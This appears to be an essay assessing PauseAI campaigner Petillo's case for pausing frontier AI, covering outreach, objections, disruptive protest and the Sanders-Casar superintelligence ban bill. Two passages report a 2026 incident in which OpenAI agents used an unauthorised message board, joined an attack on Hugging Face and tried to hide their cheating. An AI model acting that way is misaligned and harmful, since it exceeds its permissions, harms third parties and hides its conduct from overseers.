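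He tried to support the first claim with a spreadsheet that weighed the growth of the human population against the harm to animals. To his surprise, the total came out positive on assumptions he considered reasonable, so he concluded that he shouldn't base the argument on adding up welfare. One reader objected that the suffering humans cause is tiny compared with what evolution has caused, for example through parasites that have tormented insects for millions of years. The same reader agreed that technology ought to reduce suffering and that this would take global coordination. Another pointed out that institutions often ignore cheap improvements for decades, so people could start improving things without first understanding the whole problem.

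None of this requires anyone to give up modern life. Petillo thinks returning to pre-agricultural living would mean mass death, and he objects to people who refuse to discuss a problem because they dislike the solution they assume will follow. The pessimist case is useful for understanding some of PauseAI's members, but a campaigner who opened with it would probably alienate the optimists.

### Explanations for newcomers

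New members often ask why PauseAI concentrates on frontier models when AI is already causing harm. Petillo answers that frontier training is the largest source of "unknown unknowns". A training run can produce capabilities that nobody predicted, people then build technologies on those capabilities, and each technology affects society in further ways. The possibilities multiply at every step, so intervening at the start is simplest. He accepts that this would delay good effects as well as bad ones.

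Haimes objected that recommendation algorithms and military targeting systems do harm without frontier language models, and that a pause would leave them in place. Petillo answered that drones able to find and kill people on their own are recent, and that managing existing uses is complicated, though he doesn't oppose trying. Haimes seems right about the older systems. Petillo's answer explains why PauseAI starts with the frontier, but a listener upset about an existing system would need a different remedy.

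Some newcomers without a technical background, such as a schoolteacher, feel they have no right to an opinion. Petillo compares their view to a blurred picture of two people shaking hands. A sharper picture would usually show the same scene, but it might reveal that one of them is holding a knife behind their back, which changes what the picture means. An expert who sees the knife should point it out, but one who only corrects whether a background cloud is wispy or fluffy has no grounds for dismissing the newcomer's view. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, and it applies to reassuring details as well as alarming ones. It works less well if the important detail takes years of study to recognise, because the newcomer then has to decide which expert to trust.

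Other people enjoy using ChatGPT and wonder whether PauseAI thinks they are bad people. Petillo says no. In his view, someone can use a technology and still believe, without contradiction, that it shouldn't exist because of its effects on society. One person giving it up wouldn't noticeably slow the industry, and shaming others into doing so could start a culture war. As a campaigner, he cares about what policy requires of the companies. His position removes a reason not to join PauseAI, and it makes sense for a movement that wants a treaty rather than a boycott.

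### Why Petillo wants to address the public

Petillo wants advocates to start early, partly to give politicians the support they say they need. He also argues that this work can't wait until a disaster changes everyone's mind, because people will interpret an AI disaster using ideas they already know, and a government without a prepared policy may make poor decisions in a hurry. He compares PauseAI's work to carving out a riverbed before a flood. He adds that AI becomes harder to govern as the economy comes to depend on it, as happened with fossil fuels.

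Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that warning people about AI has made things worse. Landau-Taylor claims that activists inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading labs by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are now making the same mistake with Western governments.

Petillo dislikes the essay but accepts much of this history. He thinks early advocates were mistaken to look for a way around coordination. They believed humanity could not cooperate, so they hoped a decent person who understood the problem would build superintelligence first and use it to protect everyone. They therefore took their warnings to ambitious people with money, who heard mainly that AI would be powerful. Petillo thinks Yudkowsky has largely moved away from this approach but still treats a shutdown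 as a way to gain time for enhancing human intelligence. Petillo thinks a shutdown should be lasting. In his view, human intelligence created the problem, and as long as ruthlessness is a winning strategy, any technical solution will serve whoever seeks power most ruthlessly.

This is a plausible reading of the early history, since a member of the public who hears about superintelligence can't found a lab to build it. But it only partly answers Landau-Taylor. Voters who learn that AI could be supremely powerful might want their country to get it first, and Petillo says many American conservatives already think this way. So a public campaign has to explain why nobody would control such an AI, as well as how powerful it would be.

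Tsvi, a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, passed on a different worry, that more skilled political operators could take over a mass movement. For example, AI companies might set up a sham regulator that blocked their competitors and exempted themselves. Tsvi still supported campaigning for a halt. PauseAI's side replied that a specific demand and an organised membership would make a takeover harder. That seems right, though companies could still weaken a treaty while its details were being negotiated.

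There is also some disagreement about whether elites are still worth approaching. Ruthenis argues that advocates have already convinced nearly everyone they could among the specialist audiences they usually address. But Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign. This suggests that many politicians were still open to persuasion.

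### When extinction does not persuade

Petillo thinks two partisan stories about AI are forming in American politics. In the liberal one, talk of superintelligence is hype, while greedy corporations use AI to harm marginalised people, so governments should regulate particular uses. In the conservative one, advanced AI will bring great economic and military power, so the United States must beat China to it. Petillo says both stories end in the world's destruction because neither includes the danger of AI itself. He expects them to become harder to change as people fit new evidence into the story they already believe.

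This is in some tension with his experience of flyering. A volunteer who reads that most people pay more attention to jobs or deepfakes will naturally talk about them, even though Petillo doesn't quite tell campaigners to lead with them. Someone whose main worry is deepfakes may then conclude that a law against deepfakes is enough, which is close to the liberal story.

Petillo connects nearer harms to extinction by treating both as forms of the same loss of power. Ordinary people are losing control over their lives to large corporations, and humanity as a whole could lose control to machines. A campaigner can move naturally from one subject to the other this way, but only if the conversation gets that far. Petillo himself approves of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law that helps people get non-consensual intimate images removed from websites, but he would rather hand out flyers for laws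 that affect where AI is going.

Experience within PauseAI is mixed. One campaigner there spent about a year weighing which risks to raise, and at first expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction later. The campaigner persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now thinks PauseAI should emphasise extinction first in everything it does, including protests about more immediate issues.

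On the other hand, a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The Australian group keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists, and returns to it when someone raises a subject such as data centres. Alfour also says that ControlAI won lawmakers' support by talking about extinction, after some people had advised it to focus on current issues. That is good evidence that the subject doesn't put all politicians off, but lawmakers in a private briefing are a very different audience from people in the street.

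It seems reasonable to start with whatever worries a passer-by, as long as the campaigner goes on to discuss extinction and explains why a pause would address both. Wilson's pilot can't confirm this, because all four of its texts were about catastrophic risk, not jobs or deepfakes. Volunteers using Petillo's clipboard could test it roughly by alternating between two opening lines and counting the sign-ups for each. A month later, they could ask the people who signed up whether they would still want a pause if a new law had dealt with the harm that first concerned them.

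## Making the case for a pause and answering objections to it

*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, Petillo's 2025 April Fools' post, argues that visible disasters turn the public against a technology. He blames Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima for the decades-long stagnation of nuclear power, which is statistically safer than fossil fuels. Accelerationists who want long-term progress should therefore accept safety measures now, because an early AI disaster could slow development for decades. For PauseAI, the concern is that modest safety rules might prevent minor disasters while development continues towards an existential one. Petillo compares this to equipping a car for rough ground so that it drives more smoothly off a cliff.

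Petillo ends by telling anyone who liked the idea to check the date, and warns that clever schemes in complex systems often have unintended consequences. Some readers took the argument fairly seriously anyway. One agreed that accelerationists would do better to accept a slowdown but disagreed that safety advocates should push for speed. Another replied that if AI safety isn't a game, people should try their best to win, and a clever scheme could occasionally be right. A third pointed out that all three accidents happened in the peaceful use of nuclear power, so the analogy leaves out the arms race. This is a good point, because a disaster might stop civilian uses of AI without stopping military ones.

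Petillo admitted that his closing argument was weak. Three days later he published a proper rebuttal, *Explaining the Joke*.

### Whether early campaigning backfires

The objection behind the joke has several versions. Calling for a pause now could use up political goodwill that campaigners will need later. A long pause may be impossible before a "warning shot", meaning an AI failure serious enough to change public opinion, in which case earlier work would be wasted. Early demands could also make safety advocates look alarmist, and campaigners without expertise might win a pause for the wrong reasons.

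Supporters of a conditional pause also worry about public campaigns. They want development to stop only when tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and to resume once the developer can show that the risk is under control. Safety researchers could then study more powerful models before the pause began, and clearer evidence of danger might help it last longer. But campaign messages have to be short, so the demand would probably become a simple "stop". Public pressure might also lead companies to choose safety work that looks good over work that helps, and governments to pass token measures comparable to banning plastic straws.

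Petillo mostly answers that the reaction to a disaster depends on ideas and policies people have prepared beforehand, and the events of 2026 give this some support. In July, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling for an immediate pause. He quoted a description of the agents by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. The same incident led two worried people to opposite policies, which suggests that a warning shot doesn't settle the matter by itself. It doesn't show that PauseAI's earlier work influenced anyone.

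The worry about appearances is harder for Petillo to answer. A simple demand has one advantage here, because outsiders can check whether a company has stopped a training run more easily than judge its alignment research. But PauseAI's loose definition of the frontier lets companies relabel what they are doing.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that people in AI safety worry too much about regulating badly. Grace thinks the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident. Grace compares refusing to stop for fear of never starting again to being on fire and refusing help in case one can never get warm again. This is persuasive for anyone who already shares Grace's view of the danger, but it doesn't address rules that slow careful companies more than reckless ones,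 which could leave the world worse off than no rule.

### The five-minute pause

Critics often ask what a six-month pause would achieve. Petillo replies with a thought experiment about a pause that lasts five minutes but is international and actually enforced. Nobody could do useful safety research in five minutes. But such a pause couldn't happen without a good deal else being true:

1. Nations have negotiated an agreement that includes monitoring and enforcement.
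2. Each government believes in it enough to give up some sovereignty.
3. Each government can act on that belief because its constituents agree.
4. The public understands AI well enough to care, and has a democratic way to express its concern.
5. Neither corporate lobbying nor political polarisation has drowned the public out.

A world that met these conditions would be much better placed to make decisions about AI, so Petillo cares more about creating that world than about the pause. He adds that trying to get a pause is the best way to find out which conditions are missing.

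This is a good reply to the claim that short pauses are useless, but some of its inferences are weaker than others. An authoritarian government could sign an agreement without consulting its citizens, and a frightening incident might push a few leaders into a deal that most voters had never heard of. Such a pause would still imply monitoring and communication between governments, but it would be much weaker evidence of public understanding or a healthy democracy.

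Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later announced a real delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This delay is far longer than the imaginary five-minute one, but it needed none of Petillo's conditions because one company chose it and can end it, and no competitor has to stop.

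Amodei does not want a general pause either, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The comparison supports Petillo's view that the length of a pause is a poor measure of its value. It also shows that his conclusions depend on the pause being "international" and "enforced", and that a pause without these conditions may imply very little.

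A pause by one company could still be worthwhile. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which a leading lab stops frontier training, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody else follows. The lab could define the pause around its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone at once, and then adapt the definition with other companies and countries. Treaty negotiators would then have a tested definition to start from. Anthropic's delay is narrower, because it applies to one model's pretraining while smaller-scale research continues.

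### Ten letters to a legislator

Petillo's conditions depend on politicians hearing from the public. In *Explaining the Joke*, he writes that 5 to 10 personal letters could be enough to change a legislator's stance, especially on a new issue where the legislator has no settled opinion. He suggests that a volunteer organise a local information session with a letter-writing workshop, then ask the representative for a meeting. Each letter needs only a paragraph or two, with a request clear enough that nobody mistakes it for the opposite request.

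The ten-letter figure comes from the few conversations with politicians that Petillo described to Haimes. At ten letters per district, 4,350 letters would cover all 435 districts of the House of Representatives. If that were enough to win votes for a pause, campaigners could get one with little effort, so it seems more likely that ten letters get a legislator's attention than a vote. PauseAI could test this by sending letters to randomly chosen offices and comparing what legislators who did and didn't receive them later say or sponsor.

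### The dispute over disruptive protest

Petillo also defends the reasoning behind protests that most people dislike, such as throwing soup at paintings, although PauseAI doesn't use these tactics. He draws on *Designing the Revolution*, a series by Roger Hallam of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam counts it as a success when an onlooker supports the cause but can't stand the protesters' methods, because he thinks only support for the cause matters.

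Hallam also doesn't mind if only a small minority likes the protest. That minority contains the people willing to take risks, who already believe in the cause but need convincing that the organisation is serious. The authorities then face a dilemma, since ignoring the protesters lets the movement grow, while overreacting wins it sympathy. Eventually the movement becomes large enough to force changes that ordinary democratic politics would not deliver in time.

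Petillo disagrees most strongly with Hallam's treatment of disruptive and incremental campaigning as rivals. He thinks extremists set the boundaries within which moderates get results, so each needs the other. PauseAI keeps its own protests legal because it wants to be open to everyone, and some people are reasonably uneasy about joining a group that encourages lawbreaking.

A commenter pointed out that the onlooker may have supported the cause before the protest and may support it less afterwards. The commenter cited the paper *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which compared responses to moderate, extreme and highly extreme protests.

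| Tactics | Support for the movement | Identification with the movement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moderate | 3.07 | 2.70 |
| Extreme | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| Highly extreme | 2.62 | 2.28 |

Support fell by about half a point between moderate and extreme tactics, then barely changed. Identification, or how much people saw themselves as belonging with the movement, kept falling. Other experiments in the paper used fictional protests by Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump.

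Petillo replied that support for a movement, support for its cause and willingness to join its protests are different things. The paper is mostly about the first, and he cares more about the other two. He accepted that the Trump experiment gave some evidence of damage to the cause, but doubted that this would carry over to AI or climate change. Opinions about Trump are highly polarised, whereas support for action on AI is broad and lukewarm. He also noted that the question hardly affects PauseAI. He had joined two of its protests and seen only positive reactions, apart from the occasional "good luck with that!"

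His distinction is fair, and averages can't refute Hallam's claim about recruitment. If 95 people in 100 became less sympathetic and five became committed activists, average sympathy could fall even though Hallam had gained the recruits he wanted. But Petillo offers no evidence that this happens. For a group that needs ordinary constituents to write to their representatives, the results are a good reason to keep protests lawful and moderate.

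### Directional, implementation and trust objections

By September 2026, Petillo had become frustrated with a different kind of criticism. He uses the name "abstraction equivocation" for rejecting a proposal about goals because of details that the critic has assumed, or distrust of whoever would settle them. To avoid this, he sorts objections by what they are about:

- **Directional objections** concern priorities and basic assumptions. Someone might say that fears of extinction are overblown, alignment is more or less solved, and innovation should come first.
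- **Implementation objections** concern specific mechanisms. Someone might say that a bill defines superintelligence so loosely that it covers ordinary technology.
- **Trust objections** concern the people who will fill in the details. Someone might say that any AI agency will drift from its purpose, gather power or end up protecting the largest companies.

Petillo disagrees with all three examples to varying degrees, but considers them legitimate because it is clear what kind of answer each one needs. For example, a better monitoring system won't persuade someone who thinks the goal is wrong.

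The categories are relative. International coordination is a direction compared with any particular system of inspections, but it is also one way to implement the goal of preventing extinction. Two people can therefore reasonably place the same objection at different levels, so the scheme is more useful for sorting out a conversation than for ruling an objection out.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Petillo expected this confusion to matter more once Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the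 "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue international agreements and use policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The two lawmakers unveiled the bill, then unnumbered, on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December.

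Critics have good grounds to object to how the ban would be implemented. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that people could easily modify to do so. Matching humans is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and some existing models arguably qualify already. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to deceive humans. The OpenAI agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so a strict reading might ban models that companies have already built. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but that depends on how narrowly the legal text defines these terms.

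### The race with China

Petillo thinks the most significant objection is that the United States can't slow down because China would race ahead. He told Haimes that people who argue this misunderstand what an agreement is, because a treaty would bind China as well. He said nobody was seriously advocating a pause by one country alone. He accepted that monitoring and enforcement are hard and that negotiators would have to think through all the ways a country might cheat. But governments can't solve these problems without starting to talk. He also thinks the advocates of a race fail by their own standards, because companies with poor security are giving away whatever lead they have.

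This is a reasonable answer for a treaty. A critic who says China would cheat should explain which monitoring would fail or why China would never accept monitoring that worked.

The answer doesn't fit the Sanders-Casar bill nearly as well. The bill would pause development in the United States first while pursuing agreements with other countries, and Casar has acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors' own summary includes the domestic pause, so these critics aren't assuming a missing detail. The strength of their objection depends mainly on whether the pause would last longer than the American lead.

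Petillo's remark about unilateral pauses is also out of date. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed set on racing regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thus takes the China objection seriously but doesn't treat it as a reason never to pause. But Lifland also thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement is probably necessary eventually.

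### Regulation and monopoly

Others object that regulation would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Petillo replies that they are imagining paperwork that costs every company the same, and rudely tells them to read the bill. He says most actual proposals concern frontier development, where computing power costs so much that compliance adds very little. The proposals also tend to exempt projects below a certain cost, and sometimes open-source models.

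The Sanders-Casar summary defines the banned systems by what they can do and mentions no cost threshold, so Petillo's general description may not apply. A pause on the most advanced systems could even help smaller companies by giving them time to catch up. The worry about monopoly is more plausible after the pause, when companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Large companies could afford this more easily and would have more influence over the officials. This is partly an objection about trust, and no definition of superintelligence would answer it.

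### Patel's question

Petillo says he chose his most detailed example, Patel's post answering Sanders, because its mistake is subtle. Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and said he would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. But he thought a global pause would be hard to sustain, and that computing power would keep building up while it lasted, so companies could advance very quickly once it ended.

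Petillo objects that this assumes the bill doesn't control computing power adequately. Patel could be objecting that the bill has no such controls, that they are vague, or that it leaves them to an agency that can't be trusted, and Petillo can't tell which. He thinks the full argument would be that every proposal of this type needs a certain feature, that the feature has a certain consequence, and that the consequence is bad enough to reject the whole type, but Patel gives only the consequence.

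This account of what is missing is useful, but Petillo is unfair to complain that Patel had a bill to cite and quoted none of its provisions. Patel posted in early September, when Sen. Bernie Sanders's office was still describing the bill as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios reported on 3 September that the full text had not been released.

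The announcement partly answered Patel's question by saying the pause would give a regulator time to write rules and set up model reviews. But it didn't address his point about computing power. Neither it nor the later summary mentions a limit on building data centres or stockpiling chips during the pause.

### Objecting before the details exist

It seems fair for a critic to object to a consequence of a proposal before anyone has written the details, as long as every workable version would have that consequence. The critic should name the feature that causes it, and supporters can then try to describe a version without that feature. If critics had to wait for a full text, they couldn't criticize a proposal while it is still vague and easiest to change.

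Petillo, like his critics, draws conclusions about an agreement that has no text. He infers from the idea of a five-minute pause alone that it would need monitoring, enforcement and public support. If this is a fair way to identify an unwritten agreement's good features, his critics can also use it to identify bad ones.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht prefers incremental changes to the current course of AI development over a pause, because industry still needs governments and the free world still leads autocracies in the relevant infrastructure. A pause might end in a world where neither was true. Better drafting of a domestic bill would do little to meet this concern, but a treaty that also stopped autocracies from building up their infrastructure might.

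The entrepreneur Max Hodak made a more specific objection at a conference panel. After the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, Hodak said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Petillo could reply that frontier training happens in a few enormous data centres, so inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone.

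That is a good reply for a short pause, but it gets weaker as better algorithms and chips make dangerous models cheaper to train. If the computing power needed fell about threefold a year, it would fall roughly 60,000-fold in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch far more than a few data centres. Governments could slow this by also restricting chip improvements and algorithm research, but that is a much larger request than pausing frontier training. Since Petillo wants a lasting halt, he needs to say which of these restrictions he would accept.
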